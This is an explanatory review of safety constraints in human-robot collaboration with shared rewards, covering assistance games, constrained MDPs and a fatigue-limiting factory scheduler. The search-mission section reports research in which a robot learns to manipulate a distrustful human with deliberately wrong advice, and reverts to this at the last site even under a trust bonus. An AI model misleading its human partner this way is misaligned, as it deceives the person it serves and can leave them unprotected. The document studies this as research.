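# Safety Constraints in Shared-Reward Human-Robot Collaboration

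## Shared rewards, safety constraints and the human partner's condition

In human-robot collaboration, a person and a robot work on the same task in the same place. Designers often program the robot as though one score measured the success of both. For example, a robot arm might pass gearbox housings to a worker, who fits the bearings and sends the part down the line, with the score being the number of parts finished in the shift. In the seventh hour, the worker's back aches and the work slows. The arm's software registers only a longer wait between parts, and if quicker hand-overs have raised the count before, it will hand over quickly again. The count doesn't show whether the worker is just slow or close to injury. A safety constraint is a limit that the robot must respect however much reward it would gain by crossing it, and at this workstation it would protect the worker's back.

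This problem has no established field of its own. The relevant research comes from reinforcement learning, game-theoretic work on machines that assist people, ergonomics, factory scheduling, rehabilitation robotics and hospital monitoring. Few systems combine a shared reward, a measurement of the human's condition and a limit that the software enforces. Most have only one or two of these, so evidence about the combination has to be drawn from separate cases.

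### Robots, rewards and shared rewards

A collaborative robot, or cobot, is built to work beside or in contact with a person, without a fence between them. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, an international safety standard for industrial robots, avoids the term because, as Packaging News reports, engineers can validate only an application, rather than a robot, as collaborative. The same arm may be harmless with a soft gripper but dangerous with a blade. Manufacturing Dive lists four categories of protection in the revised rules: limits on power and force, monitoring of speed and separation, a monitored stop, and guidance of the arm by hand. All four concern motion and contact, so an arm could satisfy them while the worker beside it was close to collapse from heat.

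Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. At each step the program observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the program's policy to increase the total reward. The policy is the rule that assigns an action, or probabilities over actions, to each state. The usual mathematical model is a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states and actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward for each step, and often a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

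A shared reward is one score for the whole human-robot team. It reflects the designer's model of success, which may differ from what the person wants. A plausible score can produce unwanted behavior even when a robot works alone. In a textbook example, a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt earns the most by repeatedly dumping and cleaning up the same dirt. In a team, the score can omit effects on the human partner. If it counts only finished parts, for example, the reward is the same however hard the worker has to work to produce them.

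### Assistance games

The designer can also treat the right reward as unknown. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) described a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's actual reward, but only the human observes the parameters, θ, that determine it. The robot starts with a probability distribution over θ and can revise it as the human acts. Researchers now call this an assistance game.

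One of their examples shows how such a game changes behaviour. The human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot then makes either ninety of one kind or fifty of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52, so the human very slightly prefers paperclips. A human working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But if the robot takes two paperclips as a sign of a strong preference, it will make ninety more, worth 46.8, when fifty of each would be worth 50. The human does better to make one of each, which gives up 0.04 but lets the robot infer near-indifference and make fifty of each.

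The robot can therefore learn from human behaviour, such as the slower pace of the tired worker at the gearbox station. Under a fixed team score, that slower pace is lost output. In an assistance game, it is also evidence about what the worker wants, which gives the robot a reason to ease off. This evidence is hard to interpret, since one worker may pause because of pain and another out of habit. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that the robot's belief after an action depends on the human's entire policy, because that policy determines how likely the action was.

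Recent work has made these games more practical. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a building game based on Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals, where earlier studies had around ten or fewer. Their simulated human completed 70.8% of the goal alone, using about 200 block placements and removals, and 79.8% with the assistant, using 158. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant. The method depends on an accurate model of human behaviour, and its reward counts only the blocks that still need to change to match the goal, so it ignores the player's tiredness.

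In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated play. The human-robot pair's average shortfall, measured against about 63% of the best joint performance, shrinks towards zero over many rounds. This guarantee applies to the total over those rounds and does not ensure good performance in any single round.

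None of this protects the worker's health by itself. The 2016 formulation treats θ as static, but fatigue changes within a shift, so a designer would have to include fatigue in the changing state of the world and find a way to measure it. The formulation also assumes that the human is better informed than the robot. That suits preferences, but a patient whose blood pressure is about to fall may feel nothing while a bedside monitor already shows the trend. A worker paid by the piece may also prefer to finish the order even though they will suffer for it, and a robot that faithfully serves this preference will help them do so. A safety constraint would overrule the worker, and whether it should is a question about paternalism that better inference cannot settle.

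### Physiological limits and clinical deterioration

A critical condition is a state in which continuing the task threatens the human partner's health. One way to define the boundary of this state is to set a physiological limit, a value of some measured quantity, such as heart rate or muscle load, that the person should not exceed at any moment.

Clinical deterioration happens over time. *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* defines it as a patient's move from the current health state to a worse one, with a greater risk of adverse events and death. *The Scope of Nurses' Assessment of Deteriorating Patients in Coronary Care Units* defines it in almost the same way. Abnormal vital signs may appear hours before a cardiac arrest or an unexpected transfer to intensive care, according to *Delta MEWS combined with SpO2 for identifying MEWS-based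 high-alert status*, which therefore examines the change in a vital-sign score. Among the patients the researchers used to choose their threshold, a rise of about four points identified a high-alert state at transfer with 83.7% sensitivity and 92.4% specificity.

Limits on readings such as heart rate are easy to implement in software, which only has to compare a number with a threshold. But a healthy person on an exercise bicycle can exceed a heart-rate limit and recover within minutes, and a patient can deteriorate for hours before any single reading crosses an alarm threshold. Recognising deterioration therefore requires a baseline and a history, and usually a clinician's judgement.

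### Five ways for a condition to enter a design

The weakest option is only to observe the worker's condition. For example, a screen shows a supervisor the worker's heart rate, but the robot arm keeps the same pace.

A designer can instead account for the partner's condition through a penalty, an amount subtracted from the reward for harm or strain, which enough task gain can outweigh. *Synergy Over Spiral* (2025) models warehouse order picking this way. The cobot observes the worker's fatigue and trust, then chooses a low or high level of collaboration, anticipating whether the worker will respond with normal or high effort. It maximises productivity minus a penalty P that applies if fatigue passes an ergonomic threshold. The model does not enforce this threshold as a limit, so the cobot may push the worker past it whenever the gain in output exceeds P. The reward is only partly shared,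 because the worker also weighs the physical strain of fatigue.

Another option is to cap the expected average harm over many steps, which leaves the robot free to decide how to distribute that harm.

A limit that applies at every step is stricter. Software can enforce it through action masking, which removes the options predicted to break the limit before the robot chooses among the rest. It can also use a safety filter, which changes a proposed action only as much as needed to stay within the limit, often using a control barrier function, a measure of the remaining safety margin.

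Finally, the condition can trigger a fallback, such as slowing, stopping, lowering a patient or calling for help. Hospitals already use such triggers without robots. The Royal College of Physicians' *Chart 2* (2017) sets the thresholds for the National Early Warning Score. A total of 5 or 6 triggers an urgent response, and a total of 7 or more triggers an urgent or emergency response by a team with critical care skills. A score of 3 on any one measurement prompts an urgent ward response even if the total is low, so good readings elsewhere cannot cancel one very bad reading. But detection alone is not enough. *Clinician perspectives* notes that early warning scores often fail to improve patient outcomes once hospitals deploy them.

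Amazon considered a fallback of this kind for warehouse work. *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate HELP Committee, describes Project Elderwand, an internal Amazon study of workers who pick items in its robotics warehouses. The study set a limit of 1,940 repetitions in a ten-hour shift to protect the lower back, and estimated that this would cut the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1%. Workers averaged 2,398 repetitions. The project team proposed software that would stop assigning tasks to anyone working above the limit until they had taken a break.

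Amazon did not adopt the limit. Its lawyers told the committee that a small trial had shown the tool was ineffective, and a company witness testified that the software's sampling could not enforce the limit. Amazon has called the main premise of the committee's report "fundamentally flawed". But according to the project's own proposal, the trial's success would depend on how much it disrupted operations, and the sample would be too small to establish an effect on injuries. Elderwand had a measurable proxy for strain and a proposed limit, but it did not involve a robot learning from a team score.

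### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard mathematical form for a limit on the average is the constrained Markov decision process. Each step produces a reward r and also a cost c, which might be 1 if the worker becomes overloaded and 0 otherwise. As Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, set it out, the task is to find the policy that

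maximises E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d.

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, E is the expected value, γ is the discount factor and d is the limit. If the cost depends on the state or actions of both the robot and the human, the limit is a joint safety constraint.

An invented example shows how the design choices differ. A robot sets the pace of work for one hour at a time. A fast hour earns a reward of 10 but has a 5% chance of overloading the worker, while a slow hour earns 8 with no chance of overload.

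With a penalty w for each overload, a fast hour is worth 10 − 0.05w on average, which exceeds 8 whenever w is below 40. At a penalty of 30 the robot works fast every hour, and at 50 it never does.

A limit of 2% on the average chance of overload per hour could replace the penalty. If the robot works fast in a fraction p of the hours, the average chance is 0.05p, so p can be at most 0.4. The average reward is then 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 8, or 8.8. A rule against any risk of overload at any step forbids the fast pace.

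| Rule | Share of fast hours | Average output score per hour | Chance of overload per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty below 40 | 100% | 10 | 5% |
| Penalty above 40 | 0% | 8 | 0% |
| Average limit of 2% | 40% | 8.8 | 2% |
| No risk at any step | 0% | 8 | 0% |

The best policy under the average limit chooses between the fast and slow pace by a weighted coin toss. In general, the optimal policy in a constrained process may have to randomise. Each extra percentage point of permitted overload raises the reward by 0.4, which is 40 per overload, the same number as before. Kushwaha and colleagues describe this figure, the Lagrange multiplier, as the "price" of violating the constraint, and Lagrangian training methods adjust a penalty towards it while the policy learns. Guessing 40 in advance would still help a designer little, because at that penalty the fast pace, the slow pace and every mixture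 of the two score equally.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, show that fixed penalties can fail more severely. In one of their examples, no penalty weight makes the right answer optimal, even tied with others. Low weights give solutions that break the limit, while high weights give solutions that stay further within it than necessary and perform worse. They also argue that limits help accountability, because lowering a penalty weight looks like routine tuning, whereas raising a limit from 2% to 3% is a visible change that others can contest. They accept penalties for soft preferences. A worker's mild dislike of a hand-over angle might be one, but a patient's risk of fainting is not.

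### Average limits and limits at every step

A robot can meet the 2% limit exactly and still harm particular people, partly because risk accumulates. If the hours are independent, a worker with a 2% chance of overload each hour has about a 15% chance of at least one overload in an eight-hour shift. The period over which the limit applies therefore matters as much as the number. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the fact that the probability of any violation in a run cannot exceed the expected number of violations. A designer who wanted at most a 2% chance of any overload per shift could thus cap the expected number of overloads per shift at 0.02. The robot could then work fast in only 5% of the hours, for an average reward of 8.1.

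The average also doesn't show who bears the risk. In a team of ten, a robot could work fast with the same four people all day and slowly with the other six. The team's average risk would be 2%, but those four would face 5% every hour.

The problem remains even if the robot measures fatigue. Suppose a worker is fresh two hours out of three and tired the third, and that working fast carries a 1% risk in a fresh hour and a 13% risk in a tired one. The average risk of working fast is still 5%. A robot that measures fatigue can work fast in every fresh hour and use only a third of its 2% risk allowance. The policy with the highest reward then uses the rest by working fast in about 31% of the tired hours. Output rises from 8.8 to about 9.5 and the limit still holds, but in those tired hours the worker faces a 13% risk that the robot's own measurements could have revealed.

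The same difficulty arises in medicine. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, warns that limits on expected cost may be insufficient when a rare violation is severe, and that clinicians' authority and guardrails on individual actions may be necessary. Zhao also argues against representing hard clinical exclusions only as large negative rewards, because optimisation can trade them away.

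Several stricter limits are available. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) train robots to satisfy a constraint that they stay within a safe set of states for the whole run with at least a chosen probability. They note that this constraint is not equivalent to a limit on expected cumulative cost, although such a limit can imply it if the cost is suitably chosen. They tested motor skills and navigation on a humanoid and a small drone, but not work with a human partner.

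*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) sets a damage budget that no single run may exceed, so the controller must track the damage so far. In the paper's example, the best policy takes the damaging but high-reward action until the budget is used up and then stops. A policy that doesn't track damage can stay within the budget only by never taking that action. Elderwand's limit of 1,940 repetitions per shift is the same kind of constraint, because it applies to each worker on each day and another worker's light shift can't offset an excess.

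A limit "at every step" can have more than one meaning. Wachi and colleagues distinguish a limit on the expected cost at each step from a limit that must hold at each step with probability one. Limiting the expected cost to 2% every hour would still permit the robot's coin toss, and only the probability-one limit rules out the fast pace.

That version works in the example because the slow pace carries no risk, but every real pace of work carries some. If every available action could cause harm, a rule against all risk forbids them all, perhaps even stopping, which can endanger a patient halfway through a lift. Engineers can instead require an estimate, such as predicted fatigue, to stay below a threshold at every step, but the guarantee then covers only the estimate. If predicted fatigue lags ten minutes behind the worker's actual fatigue, the robot can keep the prediction below the threshold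 at every step and still push the worker past it.

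## A search mission that weighs the human's health against time

A shared reward can penalize harm to the human's health. In *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Yang and Shi (2023) simulated a human and a robot searching a town site by site. The robot enters each site first, scans for threats and advises the human whether to put on protective gear, and the human then decides. The gear is heavy and takes time to put on, but a human who meets a threat without it gets hurt.

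The human and the robot receive the same reward, which falls by 1 for each unit of health lost and by 0.2 for each unit of time lost. The first two columns of figures below come from the paper, and the third applies these weights to them.

| Situation | Health loss | Time loss | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat, gear on | 1 | 300 | 61 |
| Threat, no gear | 100 | 50 | 110 |
| No threat, gear on | 0 | 250 | 50 |
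| No threat, no gear | 0 | 30 | 6 |

If p is the probability of a threat, wearing the gear lowers the team's reward by 50 + 11p on average, and going without it lowers the reward by 6 + 104p. The two reductions are equal when p is about 0.47. At a site with a 40% chance of a threat, the team therefore scores better if the human goes in unprotected.

### How distrust becomes useful to the robot

The human's trust depends on the robot's record, which the model tracks with two running totals, α for good experience and β for bad. Advice counts as correct if the robot recommended gear and there was a threat, or recommended no gear and there was none. Correct advice adds a fixed amount to α, wrong advice adds a fixed amount to β, and expected trust is α/(α + β). *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021), which used an earlier version of the mission, set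 these amounts at 10 for a success and 20 for a failure, because failures affect trust more. If α is 100 and β is 50, trust is 0.67. One correct recommendation would raise it to 0.69, and one wrong recommendation would lower it to 0.59.

Both papers then consider a human who practises reverse psychology, following the advice with a probability equal to the expected trust and otherwise doing the opposite.

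At the first site of the 2023 simulation, the robot puts the chance of a threat at 6%. Going without gear has an expected cost of about 12, and wearing it has an expected cost of about 51. If trust is 0.8, the robot can honestly advise against the gear, and the expected cost is about 20. If trust is 0.2, the robot can recommend the gear, knowing that the human will probably leave it off, and the expected cost is again about 20. The worst case is trust of 0.5, where the expected cost is about 31 whatever the robot recommends.

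The robot therefore benefits from a partner who reliably disbelieves it. Recommending gear at this site will prove wrong 94% of the time, and each mistake lowers trust, making the human more likely to reverse the next recommendation. Because failures change trust faster than successes do, a robot that starts with trust near 0.5 does better by losing trust than by earning it. In the 2021 simulations, which ran 10,000 missions of 15 sites under each condition, a team with an accurate robot and a reversing human averaged −768 when initial trust was 0.33 and −798 when it was 0.67.

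Guo and his co-authors call this behaviour manipulation. The robot and the human have identical rewards, so their interests don't conflict. The robot misleads the human because doing so raises their shared score.

The result depends on the assumption that distrustful people do the opposite of what they are told. The 2021 paper cites psychological research in which people sometimes behaved this way with each other, but it also simulates a "disuse" model, in which a distrustful human ignores the advice and relies on their own estimate of the danger. A robot that assumes disuse has no reason to manipulate. When the human followed the disuse model and initial trust was 0.33, the team averaged −809 with a robot that wrongly assumed reversal, compared with −711 with a robot that correctly assumed disuse. This 98-point gap is almost as large as the 100-point penalty for the health loss in one unprotected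 encounter.

### What the shaping reward changes

The 2021 remedy was a bonus for gaining trust, which shrank as the mission went on. It made the robot honest at most sites, but the robot went back to manipulating the human at the last one, where no later advice depended on the human's trust. The bonus lowered the average score from −768 to −833 when initial trust was low and the human really did reverse advice, but raised it from −809 to −763 when the human used their own judgement.

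The 2023 paper offers a way to choose the size of such a bonus. The designer first sets ε, the largest expected loss of task reward they will accept in exchange for trust. Each state of trust has a value, Φ, and after each site the robot receives a bonus of γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state), where γ is the discount factor. In the discounted sum of these bonuses, all the values of Φ cancel except the first and last. The robot therefore can't keep collecting the bonus by losing trust and regaining it, as the vacuum robot did with its dirt.

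Guo and colleagues make Φ proportional to α. With their scaling, the extra reward over a whole mission adds up to ε times the share of recommendations that proved correct, plus a constant set by the starting state. Since that share is between 0 and 1, the robot never has a reason to give up more than ε of expected task reward to increase it.

The best advice computed for the first site depended on ε and the starting level of trust. With ε at 0, the robot reversed its advice once trust fell below about one half. With ε at 30, it gave honest advice over a wider range of trust levels, and with ε at 300 it did so from most starting states. The loss of task reward stayed within ε each time. A limit of 300 is generous, however, since it equals the health loss from three unprotected encounters.

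Honest advice can still put the human in danger. At a site with a 40% chance of a threat, the shaped robot has reason to recommend going without gear, because the task reward favours it and the advice will probably prove correct. In this model, the robot can also lose trust by being cautious. If it recommends gear wherever the risk is 30%, its advice will count as wrong seven times out of ten.

The mission has a shared reward but neither of the other two elements. The loss of health is simulated, and no sensor measures the person's condition. The design's only limit is ε, which protects the task score.

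To meet a limit on harm, the robot would also need to do more than change its advice. If the chance of a threat is 40% and trust is 0.8, a recommendation to wear gear still leaves an 8% chance that the human meets a threat unprotected. A limit of 5% per site would rule out both recommendations, so the robot would need a fallback, such as skipping the site. The limit would be a joint safety constraint, because the risk depends on whether the human follows the advice.

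### Tests with people

Members of the same research group later tested versions of the mission with people. In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022), 45 participants guided a soldier through 100 houses in a video-game town while a drone advised them whether to send in an armoured vehicle first. The drone's software assumed reverse psychology, meaning that people who distrusted it would do the opposite of what it advised, and it included a bonus for gaining trust. Some participants had fairly high and predictable trust, others stayed distrustful throughout, and a third group's trust swung up and down. The researchers didn't test whether distrustful participants actually did the opposite of the advice, and they recommended trying other models of behaviour.

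In a pilot with 12 engineering students, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, assumed that people who reject advice usually choose whatever they expect to serve their own aims best. According to the paper, this assumption removes the manipulation problem as long as the human and the robot have the same values.

Two larger experiments examined what happens when the human's and robot's values may differ. In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), Bhat, Lyons and colleagues recruited 54 students, who each played three missions of 40 sites. Before each mission, participants moved a slider to show how much they cared about the soldier's health relative to time. One version of the software assumed that the player's weights for health and time matched its own. Another learned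 the player's weights from their choices but used them only to predict behaviour, and a third adopted the learned weights as its own.

When the software began with no information about people's values, the 24 participants trusted it much more if it adopted their own weights. They reported average trust of 0.65 with that version, against 0.42 and 0.45 with the others, and followed its advice at about 36 of the 40 sites rather than 28 or 29. They also reported a lower workload, but team performance did not differ significantly. In the other experiment, with 30 participants, the software started from an estimate, based on earlier players, that leaned towards protecting health. Adopting individual weights then did not increase trust, probably because the starting estimate already suited most of the group.

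These experiments support learning a person's priorities when the designer knows little about them, but they didn't test the 2023 shaping reward. The participants were students making choices for a soldier on a screen, and people may weigh health differently when the injury would be their own.

A further simulation suggests that matching a person's values isn't always enough to keep their trust. In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) paired an extremely cautious simulated human with an equally cautious robot and found that trust was generally very low. The simulated human judged the robot's advice by what happened at each site, and when threats were uncommon, the precautions usually looked like wasted time. So a robot that protects its partner well may seem overcautious even to a partner who shares its priorities.

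### The price of an injury

Any weighted reward sets a rate at which harm can be exchanged for something else. If a score subtracts 1 for each minute and 50 for each injury, a plan that saves one minute but raises the risk of injury by two percentage points leaves the expected score unchanged, because 2% of 50 is 1. In the search mission, one point of health is worth five units of time, so the health loss from an unprotected encounter counts as much as 500 units of delay. The 2021 paper leaves the units unspecified because changing them has the same effect as changing the weights. That is mathematically correct, but without units nobody can judge whether the rate is reasonable, since 500 units could mean 500 seconds or 500 minutes.

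Small changes to the weights can have large effects. Suppose a designer doubles the weight on time from 0.2 to 0.4 to make the team hurry. The penalty for entering a site where a threat is certain is now 120 without gear and 121 with it. Wearing the gear no longer earns a higher shared reward at any level of danger, even though the weight on health is unchanged.

A critic can answer this seemingly strong argument for a safety constraint by saying that every plan weighs harm against other goals, and a constraint only leaves the weight unstated. In the fast-or-slow example, the 2% average limit implied a penalty of 40 per overload. A limit at every step also implies a weight. In this mission, requiring gear wherever the chance of a threat exceeds 10% leads to the same choices as raising the weight on health from 1 to about 4.5.

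The critic is right that the rule and the weights are equivalent in any fixed situation, but they can differ when the situation changes. If the weight on time doubles while the weight on health stays at 4.5, the robot that follows the weights will accept a 20% chance of a threat before it favours gear. The rule still requires gear above 10%, and matching it would require roughly doubling the weight on health. A per-step limit thus prevents the robot from accepting more risk when its output becomes more valuable, which a fixed weight on health cannot do.

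Some constrained plans also can't be reproduced by giving each goal a fixed weight. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and otherwise as much time as possible at a base between them. No fixed weights on time in the three places can ensure that the robot learns to do this. The paper's solution changes the weights while the robot works, so that a region becomes more valuable the longer the robot stays away from it.

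Even where a suitable penalty exists, it can be hard to find. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier that had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed penalties spanning six orders of magnitude, and none hit the target, though a finer search might have found one that did. A method that adjusted the penalty during training succeeded at 15 of 20 settings.

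*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes deriving the per-step limit from the remaining safety budget, the remaining time and the context. This blocks individual actions that a limit on the expected total would permit. But if a designer divided the remaining budget by the number of remaining sites, using less of the budget at early sites would allow more danger at later ones. With a budget of 60 points for 15 sites, the first limit would be 4. If the first ten sites used none of the budget, the limit for the next would be 12. A limit meant to protect the person at every site should have a ceiling that unused budget can't raise.

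Someone still has to decide how much risk a constraint allows, and choosing 10% is as much a value judgement as choosing a weight of 4.5. The 10% limit is easier to dispute, though, because a searcher can understand a one-in-ten chance of meeting a threat without knowing the rest of the score. But if people are trapped in the next building, every minute spent on protective gear to meet a fixed limit may endanger them. The people responsible could set a different limit for such emergencies in advance, so that the searcher knows which risk applies. This would be safer than letting the limit change with the weight the software currently gives to time.

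### Whose weights, and whose aims

In the 2023 mission, the researchers chose the weights and assigned them to both partners, but a real searcher might not accept them. Suppose a searcher gives health a weight of 4.5 and wears gear at a site with a 30% chance of a threat, against the robot's advice. In the robot's model, distrust is the only possible explanation for the refusal. A robot that estimated trust from such refusals could conclude that this person does the opposite of what it says and begin to give false advice, even though the person only gives health more weight than the researchers assigned.

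Learning the person's own weights would avoid that mistake, but the robot would then also act on the weights of people who value their health too little. Discussing their experiments with the 54 students, Bhat and colleagues mention rehabilitation, where a robot has to balance a patient's tolerance for pain against long-term recovery. A patient in a hurry to get home may accept strain that sets the recovery back. The robot could learn and follow such preferences within a limit that doesn't change with the patient's impatience or the team's score. The patient should have a say in that limit, preferably before the session, when they aren't yet disappointed about stopping early.

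A robot can also pursue its own goal and try to persuade the person to adopt it. Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, tested this with 51 people who used a joystick to direct a robot arm clearing a table. The arm's software treated one bottle as the better one to pick up first, even if the user steered towards another. It estimated how willing the user was to change course, and its reward included a penalty for disagreeing with them. The arm kept moving towards the better bottle when the user was adaptable, but followed a stubborn user because the expected penalties outweighed the gain. Teams performed better than when the arm simply followed the user's preference, and trust remained high.

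The same work included an arm that always ignored the user. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) reports that this arm achieved the best task performance by definition, but users trusted it less. The penalty for disagreement is a sensible compromise when the choice is between two bottles, but it would be a poor way to protect someone's health because the outcome depends on how firmly the person resists. A robot designed to favor a slower pace would give way to the worker most determined to carry on, while one designed to favor a faster pace would strain the most accommodating worker.

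## A factory scheduler that keeps workers below a fatigue limit

A scheduler can enforce a limit on a worker's fatigue even when the worker is determined to carry on. *Safe reinforcement learning with online filtering for fatigue-predictive human-robot task planning* (Xue, Li and Zhang, 2026) describes PF-CD3Q, a factory scheduler that decides which task comes next and who should do it. Before each decision, it forecasts how tired each person would be after each task and removes the tasks that would take them over the limit.

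The factory is a simulation modelled on a real plant that makes air-conditioning ducts. One to three people and one to three mobile robots fetch flanges and duct sections, load them onto welding stations, start the machines and store the finished ducts. People do the light tasks alone, but moving heavy material takes both a person and a robot. The shared reward falls a little at every time step and rises when the line makes progress and when it completes the order on time. The reward doesn't include fatigue because the limit handles it separately.

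### How fatigue rises and falls

Each simulated worker has a fatigue level F between 0 and 1. A time step of work changes it to

F + (1 − F)(1 − e^(−λ)),

and a time step of rest changes it to

F × e^(−μ).

The accumulation rate λ depends on the person and the job, and the recovery rate μ depends on the person and on whether they are standing idle or walking. In each unit of time, work closes a fixed share of the gap between F and 1, so fatigue climbs quickly at first, then more slowly, and never reaches 1. Rest removes a fixed share of the current fatigue over the same period.

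Loading a flange onto a welding station has a λ of 0.36, compared with 0.03 for switching the station on. At 0.36, each step closes about 30% of the gap between the worker's current fatigue and 1, so one step raises fatigue from 0.50 to 0.651. A step of rest at a μ of 0.015 then lowers it only to 0.641. Seven steps of loading would raise fatigue from 0.50 to above 0.95, the limit that Xue and colleagues used in training, and returning to 0.50 would take about 44 steps of rest.

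Tired workers are also slower. The simulation multiplies the time for each job by 1 + 0.3 ln(1 + F), which adds 12% at a fatigue of 0.50 and 20% at 0.95. The shared reward therefore gives the scheduler some reason to keep workers rested, but a weak one, because those 44 steps of rest would shorten the worker's next job by only about 7%.

### Estimating each worker's rates

People tire at different rates, and the same person may tire faster after a bad night's sleep. The simulation represents this by classing each worker as weak, normal or strong and multiplying λ by 1.2, 1 or 0.8 respectively. The scheduler starts with estimated rates that are typically off by up to 20% and corrects them during the shift with a particle filter, a method that keeps many guesses at once and gives more weight to those that predict best.

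For each worker and each job, the filter draws 500 guesses at λ, called particles, from a range 30% either side of the starting value, and gives them equal weight. While the worker does the job, the filter uses each particle to predict the next fatigue reading. It then multiplies the particle's weight by exp(−(z − P)²/2σ²), where z is the actual reading, P is the prediction and σ is the typical size of the measurement error. A particle that predicted badly loses nearly all its weight. The filter's estimate of λ is the weighted average of the particles. When a few particles hold most of the weight, the filter copies those and drops the rest.

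Suppose a worker's fatigue starts at 0.50 and the reading after one step of loading is 0.651. A particle with λ = 0.30 predicted 0.630, one with 0.42 predicted 0.671, and one with 0.36 predicted 0.651. The weight shifts to the last particle, so the next forecast for this worker uses a rate close to 0.36.

Xue and colleagues also tried two versions of the Kalman filter, a standard estimator that works best when a system is close to linear. The particle filter estimated λ more accurately but μ less accurately. Recovery rates are so close to zero that different guesses for μ predict almost the same reading, which makes it hard to identify the best one. The scheduler depends more on λ because it is mainly used to predict how much a task will tire someone.

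The filter can only learn about a job while the person is doing it, so the first time someone does a job, the forecast depends on the starting guess. If loading took six steps, a worker starting at a fatigue level of 0.50 with an assumed rate of 0.36 would have a forecast of 0.942, just inside the limit. If their true rate was 0.43, they would finish at about 0.962.

### Forecasting fatigue and masking tasks

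To forecast how a task will affect a worker, the software applies the fatigue equation to each subtask in turn, starting from the worker's current fatigue, using estimated rates, and allowing for the fact that tired people work more slowly. If the predicted fatigue exceeds the limit, the software removes the task from that worker's list. A task stays available as long as at least one person can do it safely.

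A neural network then chooses among the remaining tasks. Xue and colleagues trained it by Q-learning, in which a program learns to estimate the total future reward from each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. The same mask applies during training, so the network learns to estimate each task's value when later choices also respect the limit. The software then assigns the chosen task to the nearest eligible person, robot or pair.

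If we ignore the slowdown, a worker whose fatigue is 0.60 has a forecast of 0.954 for the six-step loading job, so the mask removes the job, however far behind the order is. The scheduler can give the worker a lighter job or leave them idle. After four steps of rest, their fatigue is about 0.565, which brings the forecast just below 0.95 and makes the loading job available again.

One of the recorded runs, with one person and two robots, shows the same pattern. As the person neared the fatigue limit, after about 400 steps, a scheduler without the mask kept assigning tasks with almost no break between them. PF-CD3Q chose a different task and left more time for rest. PF-CD3Q took longer to finish the order, but the scheduler without the mask exceeded the limit several times.

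Xue and colleagues describe the problem as a constrained Markov decision process, but their method requires each worker's fatigue to stay below the limit at every step, rather than capping an expected total. It enforces this limit only through the forecast, and only when a task begins. The scheduler receives a fatigue reading at every step, but once it has assigned a task, the worker carries out all the subtasks in order. A worker who tires unexpectedly or falls ill partway through gets no relief until the task is over. Xue and colleagues list fallback strategies for emergencies as future work.

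### Results in the simulated duct factory

The main experiment compared four learning methods, DQN, D3QN, PPO and PPO-Lag, each with and without the filter and mask. DQN and D3QN are forms of Q-learning, and D3QN with the filter and mask is called PF-CD3Q. PPO adjusts the policy directly instead of learning a value for each action. Without the mask, DQN, D3QN and PPO had a penalty for overwork in their reward. PPO-Lag used Lagrangian training. A violation occurs each time a worker's fatigue passes the limit, and an episode is one production order.

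| Learning method | Violations per episode, no mask | Violations per episode, mask | Mean completion time in steps, no mask | Mean completion time in steps, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.222 | 0.002 | 1316.47 | 1332.87 |
| PPO | 0.189 | 0.000 | 1360.39 | 1324.21 |
| D3QN (PF-CD3Q with mask) | 0.258 | 0.011 | 1281.86 | 1300.24 |
| PPO-Lag | 0.267 | 0.000 | 1329.02 | 1324.87 |

The mask nearly eliminated violations whichever learning method it was paired with, so the reduction came from the mask and its forecasts rather than from Q-learning. PF-CD3Q had the most violations of the four masked versions, but its advantage was speed. It finished 1.4% later than unmasked D3QN, the fastest method, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.219). The limit may still have caused some delay, but the experiment could not distinguish it from chance.

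These averages cover nine combinations of people and robots, but almost all the violations without a mask happened when one person worked alone with the robots. With three people, no method exceeded the limit. Under unmasked D3QN, a lone worker exceeded it 0.75 times per episode on average, about three times the overall figure. PF-CD3Q reduced this to zero, and its orders took less than 1% longer.

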